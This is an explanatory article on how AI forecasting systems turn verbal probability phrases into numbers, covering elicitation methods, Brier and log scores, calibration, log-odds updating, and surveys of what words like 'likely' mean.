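# Turning an AI's verbal forecasts into probabilities and combining them

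## What a usable probability is and where verbal forecasts come from

A probability forecast expresses how likely a future event is as a number from 0 to 1. Zero means the event cannot happen, 1 means it must, and 0.7 means that about seven in ten of the many events given that number should happen. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make such forecasts. Researchers ask them, for example, whether a regulator will approve a drug by December, usually let them search the news, and later compare the forecasts with what happened.

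A language model outputs text, however, and often expresses its judgment as a probability phrase, a word or short phrase such as "probably" or "highly unlikely" that expresses how likely something is. A person can act on such a phrase, but a forecasting system needs a number to grade thousands of forecasts and combine several into one.

### Where the hedged text comes from

Many verbal forecasts come from forecasting agents, which are language models that search and read over many steps before they answer. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, observed that such agents list their findings, weigh them in prose and then attach a probability, with no calculation leading from the evidence to the number. Other systems deliberately separate research from forecasting. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and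 Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had agents research 1,499 questions on the web, then used a single model call to turn the research on each question into a probability. This let them give GPT-5's research to Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later. In such a chain, the second model receives the first one's judgment only through its prose.

Hedges tend to get lost when AI agents pass text to one another. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through a chain of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, telling each to share the important parts with the next agent. Of the 26 items they had marked in the article, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted, while hedges such as "likely to increase" vanished early. In a companion experiment, texts that began with very different degrees of certainty drifted towards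 the same moderate confidence. A hundred relays through one model is an extreme case, but the early losses matter for ordinary systems too. A "likely" that has passed through several summaries may reflect the summarizer's habits more than the first agent's judgment. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) traces the problem to the handover, where an agent torn between several answers passes on only one of them, without the doubt.

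Verbal forecasts also come from archives of documents written by people. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, extracted 237 forecast events from 14 documents produced by the private intelligence firms Stratfor and Jane's or published as US National Intelligence Estimates. One forecast gave a cleric a "fair chance" of winning a seat in an Iranian assembly. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied a unit whose analysts put numbers next to the words, as in "very unlikely [1/10]". Roughly 16% of its forecasts still had no number, because they used words such as "could" or "might" that the unit considered too imprecise to convert.

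According to *Verbal probabilities*, organisations from intelligence agencies to medical practices prefer words to numbers, partly because a figure suggests more precision than the evidence supports. The objection has some force against a forecast of 0.63, but avoiding numbers doesn't help anyone who has to check how accurate the forecasts were.

### Why "likely" cannot be scored or averaged

Scoring a forecast means measuring how far it was from the outcome. This is hard to do with a verbal forecast because people attach different probabilities to the same word. Lehner and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's readings of "likely" ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. If the event happens, the forecast looks good to a reader who took it as 0.8 and poor to one who took it as 0.3. Even people in the same profession can disagree this much. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European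 Avalanche Danger Scale*, nineteen professional avalanche forecasters put "likely" anywhere from 8% to 64%. Lehner and colleagues also expect memory to be a problem, with forecasters recalling "fair chance" as a high probability if the event happened and as a low one if it did not.

Verbal forecasts also can't be averaged, because "likely" ranks above "unlikely" but the words don't specify how far apart they are.

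The event in a forecast can be as vague as the probability. Stratfor once forecast that Iran's nuclear crisis would likely end with Tehran "backing down", but if it ended in a negotiated settlement, it would be hard to say who had backed down. Mandel and Barnes could not clearly determine the outcome for about 20% of the forecasts that had numerical probabilities, mostly because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough.

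### The question behind the number

The remedy is to define the event exactly before anyone forecasts it. A binary question has two possible outcomes, yes and no, and its resolution criteria are the written rules that decide between them. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example of whether a federal law establishing the US road-safety regulator's authority over automated driving systems will be in force by the end of January 2027. The answer is yes only if, by 31 January, the President signs a bill that explicitly grants that authority. Executive orders, agency rules and state laws do not count. FutureSearch advises users to give the model the criteria word for word. A model working from a summary could easily include the chance of an executive order on self-driving cars in its forecast, even though such an order would leave the answer at no.

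The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting website, recommend a test that they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test, but a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 passes.

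Once the question is fixed, its outcome is coded as y = 1 for yes and y = 0 for no. The forecast estimates the event probability, the chance that the event happens given what one can know on the day of the forecast. Nobody observes this probability. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question has only one outcome, so it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% forecast from a poorly calibrated 60% one.

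### Event probability and answer confidence

Answer confidence, the chance that a model's answer is correct, is easy to mistake for the event probability. Suppose a model writes of the driving bill, "I am fairly sure it will not happen." Its answer is no, and "fairly sure" describes that answer. If we read "fairly sure" as 0.8, the answer confidence is 0.8 and the event probability is 0.2. A program that extracts the confidence phrase and records 0.8 as the event probability has reversed the forecast.

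On a binary question, an answer given with confidence c converts to an event probability of c if the answer is yes and 1 − c if it is no. But a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it is a confidence or an event probability. *AlphaBet* (2026) prompts the model for the probability that the event occurs, while *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) prompts it for an answer and a score for how certain it is that the answer is correct. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a test of forecasting agents, uses event probability for yes/no questions and confidence in the chosen option for multiple-choice ones. On a multiple-choice question, that confidence does not determine the probabilities of the other options. If the model has a confidence of 0.5 in one of four options, the remaining 0.5 could be divided among the other three in any way.

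The distinction also matters when borrowing methods from research on model uncertainty. Much of that research aims to catch wrong answers, so it measures confidence in the answer, as do the 24 methods compared in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Before using one in a forecasting system, developers need to check whether its confidence refers to a yes or a no.

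Confidence can also be about the estimate itself. "I am fairly sure it's a coin toss" expresses an event probability of 0.5 and some trust in the evidence behind it. The agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) stores these separately, with one field for the probability and another for a confidence level of low, medium or high. Other fields hold the evidence for and against.

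### Two ways to score a forecast

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast p and the outcome y, averaged over questions:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. In the mix-up over the driving bill, if the bill fails, correctly reading "fairly sure it will not happen" as 0.2 scores 0.2² = 0.04, while inverting it to 0.8 scores 0.8² = 0.64.

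The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0.7 scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Higher scores, closer to zero, are better, though many authors flip the sign and call it log loss. The two scores differ most at the extremes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%: the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only values from 0.1% to 99.9% on binary questions.

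Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the event probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

and the right-hand side is smallest when q = p. The plain absolute gap, which looks more natural, lacks this property. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and states q can expect an absolute gap of 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps shrinking until q reaches 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Lehner and colleagues used the absolute gap because it is easy to understand, and were careful not to call it proper.

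Counting correct yes/no calls is even cruder, because it ignores how confident each forecast was. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, which Alice forecasts at 0.6 and Bob at 1. Both forecasts count as a yes, so both are right 60% of the time, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better).

### Calibration, and telling events apart

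A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. In the question set of Bosse and colleagues, about 29% of the questions resolved yes, so a forecaster who answered 0.29 every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated. A useful forecaster must also give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, which is called discrimination, resolution or refinement.

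The Brier score contains both. After sorting forecasts into bins, one can write it as

Brier = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

where the calibration error is the average squared gap, bin by bin, between the mean forecast and the observed frequency, and refinement measures how far the frequencies in the bins spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty depends only on that overall rate r and equals r(1 − r), here about 0.207. Bosse and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5, with an error of 0.015 against 0.018. It was worse at separating outcomes, with a refinement of 0.067 against 0.076, and ended with the worse Brier score, 0.155 against 0.149. The two failings call for different repairs. If a forecaster's 0.6 reliably means 0.75, a simple relabelling fixes it. No relabelling that keeps the forecasts in order can help a forecaster who ranks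 the wrong events on top.

### Log-odds

Several later calculations run on another scale. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4, or four to one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(p/(1 − p)), and to return, p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | −2.94 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
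| 0.80 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.94 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

The log-odds scale runs from minus to plus infinity, with even chances at zero. It spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, so the step from 0.95 to 0.99 is longer than the step from 0.50 to 0.80. Swapping yes and no only changes the sign, so the inverted reading of the driving bill moves the forecast from −1.39 to 1.39.

Evidence also adds up on the log-odds scale. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event will not. For example, a probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 0.25. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.43. In log-odds, this is the sum −1.39 + 1.10 = −0.29. Cao and colleagues have their agent combine evidence this way. They note that the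 multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the outcome, so their agent must merge or drop factors that share a cause.

### Five reports on one question

Now suppose that five models each research the driving bill and write a report. The reports are invented, and between them they call the bill's passage "likely", "highly likely", "probably", "better than even" and "unlikely". All five phrases concern the event, so direction is not a problem here. A show of hands gives four to one for yes, but it counts "better than even", which barely leans, the same as "highly likely". It also ignores the possibility that the four read the same optimistic article and the fifth read something else. Getting from these five phrases to one probability that deserves trust takes six steps:

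1. Get a judgment on the exact question out of each model, as a number or in words.
2. Find the phrase in each report that carries the forecast, and check which event it concerns and in which direction.
3. Assign each phrase a number, using a fixed table, a second model that reads the report, or a record of how often events followed that phrase.
4. Combine the five numbers into one event probability.
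5. Correct the combined number if past results show that such numbers come out too timid or too bold.
6. Score the result on questions whose outcomes the models could not have known, against simpler ways of doing the same job.

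## Asking the model for a number or accepting its words

The first of the six steps is to get a judgment from each model. The developer who writes the prompt chooses the form of that judgment, and five forms are in common use. The table gives invented results for one model on the driving bill.

| Channel | What the developer requests | What might come back |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | The probability that the bill becomes law, from 0% to 100% | 32% |
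| Fixed verbal scale | One phrase from a list of seven with defined meanings | "unlikely" |
| Free prose | A report on the bill's prospects | "Passage before the deadline looks unlikely" |
| Token probabilities | Yes or no, plus the probability the model gave each word | Yes 0.31, No 0.66, so 0.31/0.97 = 0.32 |
| Repeated samples | The percentage again, twenty times over | 25% to 40%, with a median of 32% |

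### A stated percentage

Asking for a percentage adds one line to a prompt and works with any model, including those that run only on a vendor's servers. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the typical method in research on forecasting with language models and says the resulting forecasts are often overconfident.

Prompts that ask for a number vary in wording. The prompts in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) include one that has the model consider 100 similar cases and another that tells it not to favour round numbers. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) asked for a range and then a most likely value, which worked slightly better than asking directly for a number and a confidence level.

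Some developers separate reasoning from formatting because a rigid output format may harm a model's reasoning. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), a model first reasons in prose and ends with a probability. In a second call, GPT-4o-mini copies that probability into a field that accepts only numbers from 0 to 1. The first prompt mistakenly asks for a small probability if the model thinks the question is unlikely to resolve no, when the probability should be large. So even numerical forecasts need to be checked for reversals of yes and no.

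A model can also give a correctly formatted number after muddled reasoning. One of Lu's questions was whether a recall of liquid egg products would close before October 2024. OpenAI's o3 started from how quickly similar recalls had closed and answered 80%. GPT-4o-mini gave 40% as its lower bound and 25% as its upper bound, then answered 30%. The recall closed in time, so o3's Brier score on the question was 0.04 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.49.

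Percentages are also less fine-grained than they look. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, had six models rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, and the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of the responses. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale from 0 to 20, though they still preferred round numbers, even on scales with odd endpoints. These results concern confidence in answers, so 0 to 20 may not be the best scale for event probabilities.

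### A fixed scale, or free prose

With a fixed scale, the developer writes the list of phrases and the model picks one. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used a scale from 1, "extremely unlikely", to 10, "extremely likely". The developer also writes the rule that turns each choice into a probability, so nobody has to guess what the model meant by a phrase. A rule that divides by 10 turns "extremely unlikely" into 0.1, which is far too high for many events. Stretching the scale so that 1 becomes 0 leads to an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the event happens.

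Verbal labels may work better for smaller judgments than for the forecast itself. The system in *LEAP* (2026) shows the model one piece of evidence at a time. On questions with several options, the model labels how strongly each piece supports each option. A fixed rule turns the labels into likelihoods, and the system calculates the forecast from those, so the model never states a final probability.

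Free prose takes the least effort to write, since many agents write a report anyway. But a person or another model must later turn the report into a number, and the report may contain three probability phrases or none.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Some services return these probabilities, usually as logarithms. In the simplest use, the developer asks a yes-or-no question and rescales the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that they sum to 1. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for models that answer immediately, but for models that reason first it uses the probabilities they write in their answers.

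Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, applied the idea to percentages. Their system asks for a probability, looks at all the numbers the model might have written, and averages them, weighting each by its token probability. Suppose the model gave "70" a probability of 0.5, "60" a probability of 0.3 and "80" a probability of 0.1. The forecast is then

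(0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 80) / 0.9 = 67.8%

and the weighted standard deviation, about 6 points, serves as a measure of uncertainty. All this takes one call, and it recovers information that a single "70" hides.

Reading a forecast from token probabilities can go wrong in several ways. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 ChatGPT returned probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens and Gemini returned none. Some models write "23" as "2" followed by "3", so the developer has to multiply two probabilities and avoid counting the probability of numbers in the twenties toward a bare "2". *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) makes these corrections and flags cases where the visible tokens account for less than 0.90 of the total probability. Models that reason before answering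 pose a harder problem. Once such a model has written "so about 30%" in its reasoning, the "30" in its answer is nearly certain, so the token probability mostly measures whether the model will copy its earlier figure.

A more basic weakness of the yes/no version is that the probability of the token "Yes" is only the chance that the model will write "Yes". A model that gives the bill a 30% chance of passing should answer "No", and may do so almost every time, so the probability of "Yes" could be near zero.

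Evidence on whether token probabilities are better than stated ones is mixed. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that the two differed markedly in simulated consumer choices, and concluded that stated probabilities cannot stand in for token-level ones. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar trends with both on 191 hard science questions, but more variance in the token-level values. Yuan and colleagues compared the two on forecasting questions from Metaculus, with human forecasts as the reference, and found that neither was clearly better. They used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and their token measure was the average probability of the words in the model's answer, which is closer to the model's confidence in its answer than to the probability of the event.

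Soru and Marshall's result is encouraging but hard to interpret. Their system generated 150 forecasts on 15 topics in February 2024, and they checked the outcomes that October. On a test set of 72 forecasts, it had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. But the system also had recent news and trend data, and a correction they fitted to the other half of the forecasts. Any of these could account for the gain, and the paper does not separate their effects.

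### Repeated samples

The last method is to ask the same question many times. If each answer is a yes or no, the share of yeses serves as the probability, but a precise estimate takes many samples. For an event at 30%, the share has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/n), or about 10 points after 20 samples. Reducing it to 2 points takes 525 samples. This method has the same weakness as yes/no tokens, since a model that leans towards no can answer no every time.

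Sampling percentages works better, and a few samples give much of the benefit. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) predicts whether announced company mergers will close. It has one model read the reports of several research agents five times, then takes the median of the five forecasts. Lu also used five samples per question.

Every sample adds to the cost, especially when each involves fresh research. Murphy spent about $250, or roughly 12 cents a run, to run a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent five times on each of 400 questions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found repeated sampling and token probabilities infeasible for a much larger study of travel preferences, and instead had the model state a whole distribution in one answer.

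The spread of the samples does not measure how uncertain the event is, because it depends on how the developer runs the model. Soru and Marshall set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, as low as it would go, and their forecasts varied by less than 1% between runs. In one of Murphy's examples, five runs on a single question had a standard deviation of 20 points because each run searched for different things and found different evidence.

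### How much accuracy coarse words lose

Words are coarser than numbers, and the best evidence on how much this harms forecasts comes from human forecasters. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 numerical forecasts on 380 yes/no questions about world politics. Friedman and colleagues rounded these forecasts to the few levels that a set of probability words can express.

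Friedman and colleagues sorted the forecasts into bins, one for each expression, and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They used two bins for phrases such as "we judge", which convey little more than that something is more likely than not, and three for low, moderate and high confidence. They used seven for the official list for US intelligence analysts, which has narrow bins at the extremes, and also tried seven bins of equal width. They then calculated the percentage by which this rounding worsened the Brier score on each question, and averaged over questions.

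| Forecasters | Brier score before rounding | Seven official phrases | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | +0.7% | +1.9% | +11.8% | +31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | +0.5% | +0.5% | +5.9% | +15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | +0.8% | +3.3% | +17.8% | +48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +6.1% | +40.4% | +236.1% | +562.0% |

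Superforecasters, the top 2% of performers each year, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding. Their average losses are inflated by questions on which the original score was almost perfect. A 98% forecast of something that happens scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top third, makes the score about 70 times worse. The median losses are smaller but follow the same order: 1.7% for the official phrases, 10.2% for seven equal bins, 54.7% for three and 141.7% for two. The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins.

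Education, numeracy and cognitive style did little to predict who benefited from precision. Skill, practice, teamwork and an hour of training in probability did.

Friedman and colleagues rightly conclude that vague language consistently reduces accuracy, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the vocabulary. With seven well-chosen phrases, an ordinary forecaster loses less than 1%. The loss is larger with only two or three categories, or when a very good forecaster uses any coarse scale. These figures also understate the loss in practice, where readers don't always give a word its official meaning. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30% and wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took that to mean favourable odds.

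### The case for words

The difference between a 6-in-10 chance and a 7-in-10 chance is real, though small for most people. In Friedman and colleagues' data, both values fall into the same one of the seven equal bins, and erasing the differences within that bin worsened Brier scores by 2.3% on average for all forecasters and by 7.0% for superforecasters. This is evidence against the usual defence of words, which is that numbers convey false precision. Friedman and colleagues quote a standard intelligence textbook that asks what separates the two chances "beyond greater conviction".

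The same data provide a better argument for accepting words. Among ordinary forecasters, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median Brier score and improved the median logarithmic score by 7.5%, because it reduced the penalty for overconfidence. Language models are often overconfident too, so they might also benefit from coarse words. But a developer who asks for a number can always make it less extreme later, whereas the number can't be recovered from "almost certain".

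Words also come more naturally. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people can rarely compute a precise probability, and a phrase lets them approximate how confident they are. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* found in experiments that probability words convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, while numbers do the reverse. It recommends numbers for forecasts and reasoned argument for advice. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested 1,202 people on an official list of phrases. Numbers alone and words with numbers both produced better agreement with the list than words alone.

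These are good reasons to show words to a human reader, but they matter little inside a pipeline, where a program can store 0.32 and print "unlikely (32%)" when someone wants to read it.

### The same question, framed differently

Even when a model is asked for a number, its answer depends on how the prompt asks for it. Lu tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The main set had 334 questions, and for a second set of 130, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened. All the models received summaries of relevant news. One prompt asked directly for a forecast. The other asked for a film script, set after the question had resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss what happened and mention the probability their models had given it.

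On the main set, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the script. o3's Brier score rose from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 0.180 to 0.269, which is worse than always answering 50%. Only Qwen3-235B improved, from 0.192 to 0.187. On the second set, both Qwen models did better with the script and the other ten did worse.

Both prompts end in a percentage, so comparing them doesn't test numbers against words. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction, because Lu limited the script to 150 words, which left little room for weighing evidence, and told the models that the forecasters in it were never wrong. Lu's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less sensitive to these differences. The results give modest support for asking for the forecast directly and leaving room for reasoning.

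Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, studied subtler changes with more recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each of 240 everyday inferences had one sentence that strengthened it and one that weakened it, and the models gave a probability before and after reading the added sentence. In all 15 configurations, the probabilities moved in the right direction, by 16 to 29 points on average.

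One variation was to ask the model for five weighted estimates instead of one. A single estimate often comes back as 0% or 100%, which is awkward for a forecasting system because no evidence can raise a forecast of 100% and its log-odds are infinite. Averaging the five weighted estimates made such answers less common in every configuration, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most configurations, though, the forecasts also moved less in response to new evidence, by as much as 13.7 points. Jhang's items have no correct probabilities, so the study cannot show which method is more accurate. The title of a November paper, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), also suggests that asking for several estimates does not reduce bias in every case.

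Jhang also introduced the new sentence in two ways, as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". The second wording reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. When one agent passes its findings to another, the second agent may therefore give them less weight because they arrive as hearsay.

### Keeping a number beside the evidence

A developer can get both a number and an explanation from a model. Murphy's forecasting agent keeps both throughout its research. At each of up to ten steps, it chooses an action, such as a web search, and rewrites its record of the probability, the evidence and the open questions. It must also write down why the probability changed.

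When asked whether the WorldAtlas website would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, one run started at 50% and fell to 5% after an early search suggested that such renamings usually fail. It rose to 65% after finding the president's executive order. In its last step, it combined two facts it already had, that the site used static map images and that someone would have to edit them by hand, and submitted 28%. The other four runs missed this point, and the average of the five was 57%. The site did not make the change in time.

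To test whether the record helps, Murphy ran the same agent without it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets, forecasting sites and data series. The agent could still search and still submitted a final probability. Murphy reports the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Model | Without the record | Change with the record | 95% interval |
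|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.002 |

Both Gemini models scored higher with the record, and GPT-5.4 did not. The gains came almost entirely from the market questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 78.9 to 84.2, equivalent to a fall in the Brier score from 0.045 to 0.025. On these questions the agent saw the current market price at the start. The price alone scored 81.5, so without the record Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than if it had copied the price. One possible explanation is that the record kept the agent from drifting away from a good starting point. Murphy also found that the Gemini models' forecasts varied only about a third as much between runs when they kept the record, which fits this explanation, while GPT-5.4's varied slightly more. Murphy does not claim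 to know the reason, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the running number from that of the written notes.

Murphy also tried calculating the updates with a formula. Gemini 3 Flash rated, from 0 to 10, how typical each batch of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and again if it were not. The program added 0.5 to each rating, took the logarithm of their ratio, multiplied the result by a shrinkage factor and added it to the forecast's log-odds. For example, ratings of 8 and 4 with a shrinkage factor of 0.35 would move the driving bill from 20% to 24%. On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the agent that revised its own number, even though Murphy had tuned the shrinkage on those same questions. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the ratio was worse still, and often produced the wrong sign. Models seem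 better at estimating a probability directly than at estimating the quantities a statistician would use to calculate it.

The record also preserves a forecast if the agent runs out of time. In earlier trials with another model, Kimi K2.5, the agent submitted a forecast on 6% of market questions without the record and 82% with it.

### When there are only words

The best time to ask a model for a probability is during the run that produced its report, while it still has the evidence in context. The request should state the exact resolution criteria, ask for the probability of yes, and let the model explain its answer in prose alongside the number. A new call that sees only the finished report is interpreting the report's wording, even if the same model answers it.

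Conversion is unavoidable when it is too late to ask the forecaster for a number, or was never possible. An analyst may have written the forecast years ago, an outside service may supply only text, or an agent may have finished its run without anyone saving its evidence. The system should then store the original phrase along with the number it assigns, so that a better conversion can replace the first one. If nobody can return to the runs that produced the five reports on the driving bill, the number for "probably" has to come from somewhere else.

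## What people mean by probability words

Since the 1960s, researchers have asked people what probability they take words like "probably" to mean. They have surveyed students, nurses, auditors, military officers and, most recently, thousands of players of an online quiz. Most word-to-number tables, which assign each probability phrase a probability or a range, come from these surveys. The rest come from organisations that decided what the words should mean.

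### From Kent's scale to pooled surveys

In 1951 a CIA estimate called an invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The analyst Sherman Kent found that people took the phrase to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance, according to *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), a data analysis by the AI model Claude Fable 5. In a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability", Kent proposed a fixed scale for the agency. It put "almost certain" at 93%, "probable" at 75%, "chances about even" at 50%, "probably not" at 30% and "almost certainly not" at 7%, with margins of 5 to 12 points on either side. Kent chose these numbers rather than measuring them. The scale also listed "unlikely" among the phrases for an even chance, at 40% to 60%, though few readers would put it there today.

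*Perception of Probability Words* (Fagen-Ulmschneider, 2019) describes an early test of Kent's scale. Twenty-three NATO officers read sentences that differed only in the probability phrase, such as "It is highly likely that the Soviets will invade Czechoslovakia". The officers knew the scale, but their answers did not follow it.

In *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Newman (1967) collected probabilities for 41 phrases from 188 people. The answers were reasonably consistent, and "likely" averaged 0.72. But opposite phrases did not get probabilities that added up to 1. "Quite likely" averaged 0.79 and "quite unlikely" averaged 0.11, when symmetry would have made it 0.21.

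Ruth Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, "How probable is probable?", is another common source, but later papers report its results differently. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, give the middle half of its answers for "likely" as 0.55 to 0.85. Lehner and colleagues also cite Beyth-Marom for the range of 0.3 to 0.8. The two figures cannot describe the same set of answers, because the top of the middle half (0.85) would be above the top of the full range (0.8).

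*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) tabulated the average probabilities that people assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, even though the questions and settings varied.

Mosteller and Youtz also found a rule of thumb that adding "very" roughly halves a word's distance from the end of the scale, and a negation such as "un-" does the same but moves the word to the opposite end. If "likely" means 70%, 30 points short of 100%, then "very likely" is 15 points short, at 85%, "unlikely" is 15%, and "very unlikely" is about 7%. On this rule "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% instead of 100%. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) calculated the same 15-point shortfall from Mosteller and Youtz's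 averages in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) gives the most recent pooled estimate. It combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018, with samples of 11 to 683 people, and kept the 35 phrases that at least four studies covered. The averages ran from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", spread fairly evenly in between. But for 29 of the 35 phrases, the studies disagreed by more than chance would explain. Over half of the studies used students, and the set mixed medical questions with phrases that had no context.

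The 7% for "impossible" is partly a result of averaging. Nobody can answer below zero, so careless answers push the mean up. Medians are less sensitive to this, which is a good reason to use them in a table.

Merging published averages causes further problems. Duan and colleagues combined four sources into a table of 115 phrases. One source, the meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues, already includes another, Lichtenstein and Newman's study, so some respondents count twice. The merged table also ranks "quite probable" (0.60) below "probable" (0.68), probably because the two values come from different mixtures of studies. A developer who borrows such a table should at least check that its phrases are in a sensible order.

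### Medians and spreads

Two surveys with public data avoid these problems because each asked the same people about every phrase. Fagen-Ulmschneider asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, about 17 phrases. Adam Kucharski ran an online quiz, described in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, and its data include 5,174 people who each rated 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated medians and percentiles from the quiz data. The table compares the two surveys' results in percent.

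| Phrase | Survey median | Survey, middle half | Quiz median | Quiz, 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 90–98 | 95 | 90–99 |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80–95 | 90 | 75–95 |
| Likely | 70 | 65–75 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Probable | 70 | 60–75 | 75 | 60–85 |
| Probably | 70 | 60–75 | not asked | not asked |
| Better than even | 60 | 55–60 | 60 | 51–65 |
| Realistic possibility | not asked | not asked | 60 | 25–80 |
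| About even | 50 | 50–50 | 50 | 50–50 |
| Could happen | not asked | not asked | 40 | 15–60 |
| Unlikely | 20 | 10–30 | 20 | 5–30 |
| Highly unlikely | 5 | 5–10 | 5 | 1–20 |

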